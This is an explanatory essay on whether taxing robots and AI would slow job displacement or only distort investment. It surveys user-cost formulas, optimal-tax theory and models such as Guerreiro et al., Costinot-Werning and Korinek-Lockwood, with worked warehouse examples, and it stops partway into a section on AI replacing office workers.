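# Would taxing automation slow job losses from AI, or only distort investment?

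## What an automation tax is and how it changes a firm's choice

An automation tax is any tax that raises the cost of having a machine do work a person could do. The machine may be a factory robot, software or an AI service. An automation tax aimed at robots is called a robot tax. A government can get a similar result by cutting a tax break that firms receive for buying machines, which is known as a quasi-robot tax. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists older proposals for taxing automation, including a higher corporate tax rate, a levy on firms that lay people off after automating, and the loss of deductions for automation equipment. It favors a token tax, which falls on the units of text (tokens) that an AI model processes.

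Supporters hope such a tax would slow displacement, the loss of tasks, jobs or hiring as machines take over work people did. Opponents expect it to discourage useful investment and save few jobs. Both are predicting how a firm will act when it compares the cost of a machine with that of a worker.

### Tasks, machines and wages

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner, and software may take over only the invoices. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version of this idea, which orders all the tasks in a sector and divides them at a threshold. Machines can do every task below the threshold, and only people can do those above it. A firm gives a task to a machine if the task lies below the threshold and the machine costs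 less per unit of work than the wage. An automation tax makes the machine more expensive without changing the threshold, which rises as AI improves.

A worker can lose a task to a machine without losing their job. Bastani and colleagues assume a fixed workforce in which everyone finds work, so displacement in their model means that tasks move to machines while the number of workers stays the same. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns that the many published measures of how "exposed" an occupation is to AI do not establish that a firm will adopt the technology, or that anyone will lose a job if it does.

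Firms also rarely automate everything they could at once, because fitting machines into existing work costs money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms for which this integration cost rises as they automate a larger share of their tasks. Each firm stops when automating one more task would cost more than it saves. If we ignore the effect of layoffs on the firm's own sales, a tax that takes a quarter of the saving per task cuts the automated share by a quarter in this model. A firm can therefore respond gradually to a tax even when its choice on each task is all or nothing.

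### The yearly cost of a machine

To compare a robot's purchase price with a worker's yearly wage, economists convert the price into a user cost of capital. Gale and Orszag (2005), in *Deficits, Interest Rates, and the User Cost of Capital*, define this as the minimum return a firm needs to cover wear, taxes and the cost of its funds. The formula goes back to Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson in 1967. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives it from the rent that would leave an investor indifferent between buying a machine to hire out and leaving the money in the bank.

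Without taxes, the answer is simple. A machine with price *q* ties up money that could have earned a return *r*, and it loses a fraction *δ* of its value each year, so it has to bring in *q*(*r* + *δ*). Taxes then enter in three places. An investment tax credit refunds a fraction *k* of the price. Depreciation allowances let the firm deduct the price from its taxable profit, either at once or over several years; if *z* is the present value of those deductions per dollar spent and *u* is the corporate tax rate, they save the firm *uz* per dollar. Finally, the firm keeps only 1 − *u* of whatever the machine earns. The user cost *c* is therefore:

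*c* = *q* (*r* + *δ*) × (1 − *k* − *uz*) / (1 − *u*)

(Some laws make the firm subtract part of the credit from the deductible price, which adds a small term.)

The value of *z* depends on how fast the law allows the deductions. Under the five-year US schedule for solar equipment in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026), a firm deducts 20 percent of the price in the first year, 32 percent in the second and the rest over four more years. With discounting at 7 percent from the date of the first deduction, *z* is 0.89. If the firm can deduct the whole price immediately, which is called expensing, *z* is 1. *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes* (Chodorow-Reich, 2026) notes that a 2025 US law made expensing of equipment permanent.

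When *z* is 1 and there is no credit, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the corporate tax drops out of the formula. Raising the corporate tax rate, which some people have proposed as a robot tax, would then not change the yearly cost of a robot that the firm buys with its own funds.

Suppose a warehouse could buy a $100,000 robot either for packing, which costs it $23,000 a year in wages, or for moving pallets, which costs $27,500. Suppose also that *r* is 7 percent, inflation is zero, the robot loses 15 percent of its value a year (Gale and Orszag's figure for equipment) and the corporate tax rate is 21 percent, the US federal rate. Wages need no conversion because the firm deducts them in the year it pays them.

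| Tax treatment of the robot | Yearly cost | Effective tax rate | Who packs? ($23,000 by hand) | Who moves pallets? ($27,500 by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensing plus a 10% tax credit | $19,215 | −66% | Robot | Robot |
| Expensing | $22,000 | 0% | Robot | Robot |
| Deductions over the five-year schedule | $22,643 | 8% | Robot | Robot |
| Expensing plus a 10% tax on the yearly cost | $24,200 | 24% | Worker | Robot |

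The 10 percent tax leads the firm to give packing back to a worker, because the robot was saving the firm only $1,000 a year. The firm still uses a robot for the pallets, where the robot saves 20 percent of the cost of the task, the same saving that Bastani and colleagues assume for each newly automated task. The tax would have to exceed 25 percent before a worker became cheaper there. Withdrawing expensing, a quasi-robot tax, raises a robot's yearly cost by about 3 percent and changes neither decision.

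The effective tax rate in the table is the share of the return to an investment that tax takes once all deductions and credits are counted. Gale and Orszag calculate it on the return after wear, which is why it can differ so much from the rate written in the law. A negative rate means that the tax system pays part of the return. (The table leaves out the taxes that the firm's owners pay on dividends and capital gains.)

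The packing task also illustrates economists' objection that a tax harms production efficiency. An economy has production efficiency when no reallocation of inputs among firms could raise the output of one good without lowering that of another. After the tax, the warehouse uses $23,000 of labour for something a robot could do for $22,000. If the packer could have done $23,000 worth of work elsewhere, the economy is $1,000 a year poorer. If the packer would otherwise have been out of work for a year, the tax has kept $23,000 of labour in use. Much of the disagreement about automation taxes is about which case better describes displaced workers, and for how long.

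### Substitution, output and invention

The warehouse example assumes a fixed amount of packing, so the tax affects only whether workers or machines do it. This substitution effect is what most people picture when they hear of a robot tax. But a tax that raises a firm's costs may also lead it to produce less, and the makers of machines may change what they develop.

Economists measure the first two responses with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Chodorow-Reich argues that sixty years of work on investment taxes mixed up two of them. If output stays fixed, a 1 percent rise in the user cost lowers a firm's capital by roughly 0.5 to 1 percent. Once output can adjust, the long-run fall for a single firm is around 3 percent or more, because more expensive machines reduce the firm's sales and it then needs fewer machines.

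Lower sales also mean fewer workers. A textbook result puts the two effects on employment together, for a firm that faces a given wage, sells in a competitive market and can double its output by doubling its inputs:

change in employment = machines' share of costs × (*σ* − *ε*) × rise in the cost of machines

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily the firm can swap machines for workers, and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers react to price. Suppose that machines make up 30 percent of costs, *σ* is 0.7 and a tax raises the price of machines by 10 percent. Employment rises by 0.9 percent if customers hardly react to price (*ε* = 0.4), but falls by 2.4 percent if they can buy elsewhere (*ε* = 1.5). A tax that only one country or one group of firms has to pay is closer to the second case, since customers can switch to sellers who don't pay it.

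There is evidence that the output effect can outweigh the substitution effect. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) studied US manufacturing plants under bonus depreciation, a rule that lets firms deduct more of a machine's price in the first year. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change in a similar unaffected group. Cheaper capital raised both investment and employment. They attribute the rise in employment mostly to lower production costs, which led plants to use more of every input, and partly to production workers and machines complementing each other. By the same reasoning, a tax on these machines would reduce both investment and jobs.

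But that is probably too pessimistic for a narrow tax on robots. Bonus depreciation covered all sorts of equipment, much of which doesn't replace workers. Substitution may also take time to appear. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2020) examined the same kind of tax break across US counties and found a one-time rise in employment while capital kept growing, which implies that firms replace workers with machines more readily over time.

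An automation tax can reduce investment without saving a job. The firm may cancel a machine that would have needed operators, or one that would have done work nobody was doing by hand. It may also leave the task undone and sell less. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) describes how productivity gains in one industry can lower prices, raise incomes and create work in other industries, so a tax that prevents those gains also prevents that hiring.

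An automation tax's effect on invention is the hardest to determine. Developers build what they expect firms to buy, so a tax system that makes automation cheap also steers research toward it. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) argues that this crowds out technology designed to make workers more productive. If so, an automation tax might matter more by discouraging the development of new machines than by reducing what firms buy this year. The robotics industry replies that the tax would simply reduce innovation.

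### Slowing adoption, raising revenue, redistributing income

People who favour an automation tax often want it to slow adoption, raise revenue and distribute income more fairly, all at once. The warehouse example shows why the first two goals conflict. At 10 percent, the packer keeps the work, so the government collects nothing from packing. The tax on the pallet robot raises $2,200 a year but preserves no work for people. At 26 percent, people do both tasks and the tax raises nothing. Gordon and Patel make the same point in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* about the AI taxes now under discussion in Washington: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises substantial revenue can do little to slow AI down.

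Governments have a reason to want revenue from an automation tax. European countries mostly tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation shifts income toward capital, where it is taxed less. Bastani and colleagues calculate that, in their main scenario for the EU, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger but increases the government deficit by nearly 1 percent of the economy's value added, provided that public services expand with demand. But a government could fill that gap with other taxes, some of which would not affect a firm's choice between workers and machines. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on true windfall profits does not reduce the underlying investment, although such profits are hard to capture.

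Redistribution depends on how the government spends the money and on the tax's incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it. The warehouse sends the $2,200, but it may recover some of it through higher prices or lower pay. In Chodorow-Reich's calculations, a 1 percent rise in the user cost across the whole economy lowers wages by 0.3 to 0.7 percent in the long run, because workers have less equipment to work with. Workers can therefore end up paying for a tax meant to help them, although the figure may overstate the loss from a narrow robot tax, because his model treats all capital alike and has no machines whose only purpose is to replace people.

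### From 2017 to 2026

The current debate dates from February 2017. On the 16th, members of the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics law but rejected a tax on robot owners that would have paid for retraining displaced workers, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The same month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*, that a robot doing the work of a $50,000-a-year factory worker should be taxed at a similar level. He also said governments should be willing to slow automation somewhat while they worked out how to help the places it affected. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress". South Korea soon trimmed a tax credit for automation equipment, but otherwise little came of the idea until AI began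 to do office work. In August 2026 Gates returned to the proposal in an essay and added AI tokens to the things he would tax. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes him replying to critics that a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed within days, according to Fortune (2026). A month later Gates was suggesting that a unit of labour should bear the same payroll tax whether a human or a robot supplies it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). By then members of Congress had several AI tax bills of their own.

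Economists take four positions on taxing automation. Some would leave machines untaxed and redistribute the income they generate; Korinek and Lockwood, for instance, want governments to distinguish AI services that consumers buy from productive capital. Others accept a temporary tax that lasts until workers who cannot change occupation retire. A third group argues that firms automate too fast because each ignores the sales other firms lose when its laid-off workers spend less. This group proposes a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an action does to others. A fourth group thinks existing law already favours machines over workers and sees an automation tax as a way to offset that bias.

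## The case for leaving machines untaxed and redistributing income instead

Someone can accept that automation hurts some workers and still oppose taxing it. On this view, a government should let firms use whatever is cheapest, tax the larger income that results, and give part of it to the people who lost out. Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, make a popular version of this argument in *Don't tax the robot* (The Korea Times, 2025). They expect the savings from automation to create work elsewhere, and would spend the extra tax revenue on education, retraining and help changing jobs.

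Atkinson and Kim would not raise any of that money by taxing robots, because they expect such a tax to discourage investment and so reduce productivity, wages and jobs. But other taxes also do harm, and their short opinion piece doesn't compare it with the harm from a robot tax. Tax theory offers a reason to prefer the other taxes.

### Taxing the product instead of the machine

The reasoning goes back to *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), in which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved what economists now call the production efficiency theorem. They considered a government that cannot set a separate fixed payment for each person, so it has to redistribute by taxing what people buy and sell, including their labour. Those taxes distort people's choices. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that if the government sets them at their best levels, it generally should not also distort how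 firms produce.

Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose the government has chosen the best taxes it can, yet the economy could still make more of everything from the same inputs. The government could then give every household the same small extra payment. Households would buy slightly more, and firms could supply it because the economy was producing less than it could. Everyone would be better off, so the original taxes could not have been the best ones.

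The argument works only if the government can set the prices people face separately from the prices firms face. For instance, it can raise a packer's take-home pay by cutting the tax on packing work, without changing what a packer costs the warehouse.

The same reasoning rules out taxes on goods that one firm sells to another, including machines. In a competitive market, such a tax ends up in the price of the final product. The government could instead tax the final product directly, which would have the same effect on its price without changing how firms make it.

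The warehouse from the previous section shows the difference. The 10 percent tax on robots raised the cost of packing by $1,000, because the warehouse went back to a worker, and the cost of moving pallets by $2,200. If the warehouse passes all of this on, its customers pay $3,200 a year more, but the government receives only $2,200. A $3,200 tax on the warehouse's services would cost customers the same, leave both robots in place and bring in the full $3,200. The government could give the extra $1,000 to the packer. (This assumes that the packer finds other work worth $23,000. In Diamond and Mirrlees's model every market clears, so nobody is stuck without a job.)

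The Diamond-Mirrlees efficiency theorem requires that the government can tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate. It also requires that firms are competitive and that the government takes any pure profit they earn. Other conditions matter less. *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem* (Hammond, 2000) extended the result to economies with indivisible goods and some more complicated price schedules.

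### Taxing capital in the long run

Another argument applies to all capital, including machines. In the 1980s Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Chamley's model has identical households that work and save, while Judd's has capitalists who live off their savings and workers who spend everything they earn (Straub and Werning, 2020, *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*).

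People in these models live forever, and in the long run they hold capital only if its after-tax return matches the rate at which they discount the future. If a tax cuts that return, they let the capital stock shrink until machines are scarce enough to restore it. Capitalists then earn the same percentage return as before, but on less capital, while workers have less equipment and earn lower wages.

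A tax on the return to saving also compounds, so it works like a sales tax whose rate rises the longer people wait to spend. Suppose savings earn 7 percent a year and a tax takes 24 percent of that, the effective rate of the robot tax in the warehouse. A saver then has 15 percent less to spend after ten years than without the tax, and 38 percent less after thirty.

Straub and Werning showed that even Chamley's and Judd's own models do not always imply a zero tax. The result depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the return to saving changes. If it is below 1, people who expect higher taxes later save more now to make up for the lost income. A government that wants to help workers can then let the tax rise over time, because the extra saving raises wages during a long transition. In Judd's model,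 the best tax in this case climbs to a high level and stays there. If the elasticity is above 1, the best tax falls to zero, but a tax on wealth may take centuries to drop below 1 percent. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, considers the two assumptions about saving equally plausible.

Straub and Werning's result weakens the case against taxing capital in general, but it gives no reason to tax a robot more heavily than a lathe or an office building. Diamond and Mirrlees's objection to a tax on robots alone therefore still applies.

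### Nakatani and Miyamoto's model of four taxes

Neither argument so far includes robots. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, April 2026) adds them to a model of the US economy with three groups. Capitalists, 1 percent of the population, own the firms and invest in ordinary capital and in automation capital, which covers robots and AI. Skilled workers make up 45 percent of the workforce and unskilled workers the rest, and both spend all they earn. Robots replace unskilled workers fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.9) but make skilled workers more useful. At the start, robots generate only 4 percent of income, and skilled workers earn 1.65 times the unskilled wage.

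In this model, a yearly tax of 5 percent of a robot's value raises its user cost from about 22 percent of that value to about 27 percent, so capitalists keep fewer robots.

Nakatani and Miyamoto make automation capital 50 percent more productive and then vary one tax at a time. Any money left over goes to unskilled workers as transfers, which cannot fall below zero. For each tax, they look for the rate that maximizes overall welfare, measured as a percentage change in consumption.

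| Tax | Starting rate | Best rate | Overall | Unskilled workers | Skilled workers | Capitalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | 0% | 0% | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Capital income tax | 2.2% | 0% | +0.13% | Lose | Gain | Gain |
| Tax on unskilled wages | 18.4% | 12.2% | +0.16% | −0.58% | +1.05% | +1.32% |
| Consumption tax | 5.3% | 3.8% | +0.33% | −1.58% | +2.63% | +2.18% |

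The best robot tax is zero because the harm from discouraging investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. But unskilled workers would prefer a low robot tax to none, since they receive the revenue as transfers. They too lose if the rate is high. They also lose from each of the three tax cuts in the table, and Nakatani and Miyamoto found no combination of two taxes that made all three groups better off.

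The overall figure therefore depends on how each group's gains and losses are weighted. Nakatani and Miyamoto weight each group's percentage change by its share of the population. The consumption tax cut counts as an improvement because the skilled workers' gain outweighs the loss to unskilled workers, who make up 54 percent of the population. If an unskilled worker's percentage loss counted about 1.4 times as much as anyone else's gain, the cut would make society worse off.

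One of the paper's sensitivity tests gives opponents of a robot tax stronger support. When robots replace unskilled workers much more easily (an elasticity of 5), the best consumption tax rises to 44.5 percent and pays for large transfers. Unskilled workers end up 76 percent better off, and the best robot tax is still zero. So in this model, the best response to a greater threat from robots is much more redistribution rather than a tax on the robots. It's hard to imagine a government going that far, though, since skilled workers lose 58 percent. A July revision, *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), is also more cautious. It reports the zero robot tax as the result "at the baseline" and calls the best capital income tax "small" instead of zero.

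All these figures compare economies that have finished adjusting, so they leave out the years in which people lose work and look for something else. The model has no unemployment in any case. The figures also leave out what capitalists give up while they build the larger stock of machines, which makes low taxes on capital look better than they are. This matters because Nakatani and Miyamoto set the intertemporal elasticity at 0.5, within the range where Straub and Werning found that a lasting tax on capital is best once the transition is included. Nakatani and Miyamoto's finding that the best capital income tax is zero also partly reflects how low that tax was to begin with. When they instead assume that capital and labour are initially taxed at the same rate, the best capital income tax is positive.

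### Taxing AI when people buy it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the case against taxing inputs to AI. They start from a difficulty for anyone who wants to redistribute: if AI takes over much of people's work, there is less labour income to tax. In their model, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

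where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 49 percent of output when capital earns 35 percent of income, but only 18 percent when capital earns 80 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. A constant 25 percent tax on consumption is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth. Owners of machines pay it when they spend their profits, and because the rate stays constant, it doesn't penalise saving. They estimate that raising all current US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

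For AI, this means taxing services that people buy for themselves and exempting AI that firms use in production. A household would pay tax on a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service, while a factory or research laboratory would pay nothing on the AI it uses. Korinek and Lockwood accordingly accept token taxes at the retail level, but reject taxes on robots and computing hardware for now. In Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter account of the same work, they compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek held an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no input into the analysis.)

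A retail token tax would do little to slow displacement, because it exempts the firms that replace workers with AI. It can help displaced workers only through how the government spends the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours consumption taxes during the transition, and shows that such a tax reduces inequality if it funds a basic income but increases it if the government spends the proceeds on capital investment or AI subsidies.

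Korinek and Lockwood would tax machines in two situations. The first is when evasion or administrative costs limit how high consumption taxes can go. A tax on capital income is then a useful second-best, since a small one does little damage. The second, more distant situation is one in which autonomous AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of it reaches human consumers. People could then benefit only if the government took a share of that capital each year. In the simplest version of their model, the best share is around 4 percent, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. If the AI's capital grows quickly and the intertemporal elasticity is 0.5 instead of 1, the best share rises to about 11 percent, because people who will be much richer later gain more from taking extra now.

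### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption behind leaving machines untaxed is probably that the government can tax every kind of labour at its own rate. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn and seldom on what they do, so they can't raise a packer's pay without also raising that of everyone else on the same income. A tax on packing robots can, because it increases the demand for packers. Jacobs (2015), in *Optimal Inefficient Production*, found that the theorem generally breaks down once people differ in what they are able to produce. Jacquet and Lehmann likewise see AI and robotics as a challenge to it, because they may widen differences in pay before any tax or transfer. In some models a positive robot tax is then best, at least for a time, as in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*

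Korinek and Lockwood partly accept this. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that when redistribution is costly, a government should discourage technology that replaces workers, even if this makes the economy somewhat less efficient. They add that this policy stops working once labour has lost most of its value, because there is little left to protect.

The theorem also assumes there are no untaxed profits, but a few dominant AI companies could well earn them. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing those profits directly, since a firm that earns more than it needed to justify an investment would still have invested if the excess were taxed. Such profits are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

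Their argument against taxing capital income also has a gap. They prove that a government can replace such a tax with a consumption tax and leave nobody worse off, but only if each person's productivity stays the same over time and anyone can borrow freely. When AI takes over a worker's trade, that worker's productivity changes, and they may well be unable to borrow freely. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the switch would leave nobody worse off, though a capital tax isn't necessarily better for that worker.

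Governments have less to redistribute when their countries import AI. Bastani and colleagues calculate that when foreigners own the capital, the income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax at home, and may escape the capital tax too.

Even when the money is available, the theory does not guarantee that displaced workers will receive it. In Nakatani and Miyamoto's main scenario, the consumption tax cut produces the largest overall gain of the four reforms but leaves almost nothing for the transfers meant for unskilled workers.

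## The case for a temporary tax while workers cannot change occupation

Because income taxes can't target an occupation, the production efficiency theorem can fail, and a small tax on robots may do more good than harm. Models of this trade-off follow James Mirrlees's 1971 work on the income tax, in which the government knows what people earn but not how skilled they are or how many hours they work. The right size and duration of the robot tax depend on who loses from automation and whether they can move to other work.

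### How a robot tax makes redistribution cheaper

Suppose a machine operator earns $20 an hour and a production planner earns $28. The operator works 40 hours a week and makes $800. To help operators, the government pays a supplement to anyone who makes $800 a week, and taxes higher incomes to fund it. But the planner could make $800 in less than 29 hours. If the supplement is large enough, some planners will cut their hours and collect it, and the government will lose the tax they used to pay. Economists call this mimicking, and the risk of it limits how much the government can give the operators.

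A tax on robots makes mimicking less attractive. In their simplest model, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that robots and routine workers do the same tasks equally well, so a routine worker's wage equals the cost of using a robot. A 5 percent robot tax therefore raises the operator's wage by 5 percent, to $21. The planner's wage falls because planners are less productive with fewer robots. If non-routine work accounts for 48 percent of output, the paper's figure for the US, the planner's wage drops by about 5 percent, to $26.56. The planner would then have to work almost 32 hours a week to match an operator's income, three more than before. The government can therefore raise the supplement somewhat before planners start to cut their hours.

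The tax also makes production less efficient, but a small tax does very little damage. With the same figures, a 1 percent robot tax shrinks the output attributable to planners by 0.01 percent and a 5 percent tax by 0.26 percent. The damage grows roughly with the square of the tax, while the effect on wages grows roughly in proportion to the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the best robot tax is above zero whenever mimicking by non-routine workers limits redistribution and robots do some but not all routine tasks. Once robots do every routine task, there is no routine wage left to raise, so the best tax is zero.

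The argument also requires operators and planners to do different kinds of work. If an hour of planning were always worth 1.4 hours of operating, robots couldn't change the ratio between the two wages, and taxing robots would only reduce output.

This isn't Bill Gates's reason for a robot tax. He wanted to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay, whereas in Guerreiro and colleagues' model automation raises total tax revenue and leaves nothing to replace. (Bastani and colleagues' estimates for Europe, where automation worsens the public finances, are less reassuring.)

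A government would not need the robot tax if it could distinguish workers whose labour AI makes more valuable from workers AI can replace. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) considers taxing the first group and giving the money to the second. Firms adopt as much AI as they like, the total wage bill rises, and a suitable tax leaves both groups better off. The tax has to be higher when there are more replaceable workers for each worker who gains. But a tax office would have to know which accountants gain from AI and which ones it is replacing, and both may well report the same income.

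### A tax that ends when the older workers retire

In the 2022 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues model such an economy over time. Each period lasts a decade. People choose routine or non-routine work before they start working, then work for four decades and are retired for two. Some find it harder than others to train for non-routine work, and nobody can change occupation later. Robots keep getting cheaper, which lowers routine pay and raises non-routine pay.

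Guerreiro and colleagues fit the model to US pay and occupations from 1987 to 2017. They look for the income tax and robot tax that together maximize welfare from 2018 on, counting everyone equally. In their main scenario, robot costs keep falling at the fairly slow rate that fits the earlier data, and in an alternative they fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015.

| Decade starting | Best robot tax, main scenario | Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | Best robot tax, fast progress | Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage |
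|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 1.38 | 5.7% | 1.36 |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 1.52 | 0.2% | 2.79 |
| 2038 | 0.6% | 1.63 | 0.0% | 5.12 |

From 2048 the best tax is zero in the main scenario too, because by then everyone who chose an occupation before 2018 has retired.

The date matters because support for routine workers affects what young people train for. Someone who was a machine operator in 2018 had already chosen an occupation, so a generous supplement can't draw them into routine work. Mimicking limits how much the government can support that person, and the robot tax loosens that limit. People who start work later can still choose, so if the government supported them as though their occupations were fixed, the share of young people choosing non-routine work would fall by almost 40 percentage points.

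The best plan offers future routine workers little support and relies on most young people avoiding routine work. In the first decade, 88 percent of new workers choose non-routine occupations, compared with 71 percent under existing taxes. Because the support is so small, non-routine workers would gain nothing by mimicking routine workers, and the robot tax has no purpose.

These taxes are low. At 5.1 percent, the robot in the earlier warehouse example would cost $23,122 a year, just enough for the packer, who costs $23,000, to keep the job. At 2.2 percent, the robot would cost $22,484 and the packer would lose the job, even if robots had not become cheaper in the meantime. The equations also imply that a 5.1 percent tax raises the number of routine tasks done by people by about 11 percent if working hours stay the same, such as from 50 in every 100 to about 55.

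The rates also include the taxes US firms already pay, which Guerreiro and colleagues put at 1.8 percent of a robot's price after the 2017 tax reform. The best policy therefore adds about 3.3 percentage points in the first decade and 0.4 in the second. From 2038, it taxes robots less than the US did after the reform.

The robot tax raises overall welfare by the equivalent of a 0.21 percent rise in everyone's consumption, or about $105 a year for a household that spends $50,000. Routine workers who were already in the workforce gain up to 2.2 percent, and non-routine workers of the same generations lose a similar amount. These figures are relative to an economy that already has the best possible income tax but no robot tax, so they isolate what the robot tax adds.

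The fast-progress scenario is probably more relevant to AI, and it weakens the case for the tax. In the second decade, non-routine workers earn almost three times as much as routine workers, yet the best robot tax has fallen to 0.2 percent. When robots are very cheap, discouraging firms from using them reduces output more. Routine workers also work fewer hours by then, so a higher hourly wage helps them less. They depend almost entirely on the income tax and the support it pays for.

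### Estimating the tax from wage data

Guerreiro and colleagues' tax rates depend on detailed assumptions about how robots and people share tasks. In their calibrated model, for instance, robots are perfect substitutes for routine workers, which makes a robot tax unusually effective at raising those workers' pay. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derived a formula that doesn't require such assumptions. It uses only the effect of robots on wages and some standard facts about taxes and working hours.

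In a thought experiment, the government raises the robot tax slightly and adjusts the income tax so that people at every level of pay remain exactly as well off as before. Since nobody gains or loses, the change is worthwhile only if it raises revenue. The government loses revenue because firms buy fewer robots. But fewer robots also narrow pay gaps, so higher-paid workers have less reason to cut their earnings to get the tax treatment meant for lower-paid workers. The government can then adjust the income tax to encourage people to work more, and it collects tax on the extra earnings. At the best robot tax rate, the revenue lost from a small increase equals the revenue gained.

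The formula adds up the following product over all levels of pay:

robot tax = *τ* × (earnings / spending on robots) × *ε*<sub>H</sub> / (1 + *ε*<sub>M</sub>) × (effect of robots on pay gaps)

Here *τ* is the income tax rate on an extra dollar of earnings. The two elasticities measure how strongly working hours respond to pay. *ε*<sub>M</sub> is the full response, and *ε*<sub>H</sub> leaves out the part that comes from feeling richer or poorer. The last term is the percentage change in the gap between neighbouring levels of pay when the number of robots rises by 1 percent. The formula does not depend on a judgement about how much a poor person's gain should count against a rich person's loss, so it is easier to agree on than most results in this field.

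Costinot and Werning take the effect of robots on pay from estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared US local labour markets that acquired more or fewer industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. On average, 10 percent more robots would widen pay gaps by only about 0.05 percent. But Americans earn 245 times as much from work as firms spend on robots, so even a small change in pay gaps is large relative to spending on robots. With both elasticities at 0.5, the best robot tax is 4.3 percent. If people who become richer do not work any less, so that *ε*<sub>M</sub> is zero, the best tax is 6.4 percent.

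Costinot and Werning's overall range for the tax rate is 3.8 to 6.4 percent. The 2018 draft of their paper (Costinot and Werning, 2018) gave 1 to 3.7 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news office article about the journal version, also gives the lower range. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it is below 7 percent in every version. Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

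The best tax can fall as robots spread, even if inequality keeps rising. The tax depends on how much one more robot widens pay gaps, and that effect may be much smaller in an economy that already has many robots. The formula therefore divides by spending on robots. If that spending doubled and a 1 percent increase in robots still had the same effect on pay gaps, the best tax would halve. Costinot and Werning prove that in a simple economy where machines always increase inequality, the best income tax rises and the best machine tax falls as machines improve. Their proof relies on particular assumptions about production and pay, so the tax need not fall in every economy.

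They also consider a government that cannot change its income tax. The best machine tax then ranges from an 11 percent subsidy, for a government that would prefer a less progressive income tax, to a 126 percent tax, for one that cares only about the poorest. Even these large taxes and subsidies achieve only a tiny fraction of what the government could gain by reforming the income tax. Guerreiro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a January 2019 draft. With a crude income tax, the best robot tax reached 30 percent, but the result was poor for both efficiency and equality. Adding a fixed payment to everyone improved both.

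Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about the gains but differs on timing. In his US model, the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. Almost all the welfare gain comes from adjusting the income tax, and treating robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. The timing is the reverse of that in his working paper, Thuemmel (2018), where the best policy was a small tax whose value faded as robot prices fell. *Taxing robots?*, a Tinbergen Institute article on his 2019 doctoral thesis, reports that he advised against a robot tax because the gains were negligible.

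The subsidy in Thuemmel's 2018 model, which is about reducing inequality, probably arises because the model has three groups of workers instead of two. Besides routine workers and well-paid professionals, it includes people in non-routine manual jobs, such as cleaners and carers, who often earn less than a machine operator. A robot tax that raises operators' pay narrows the gap between them and professionals but widens the gap between them and manual workers. Which effect matters more can change as robots spread.

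### When the machine replaces office workers

The case for a robot tax depends on robots hurting people who earn less. AI may instead hurt people who earn more, at least at first. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual, and capital into AI and traditional capital, such as equipment and buildings. They assume that more AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and that more traditional capital raises it.

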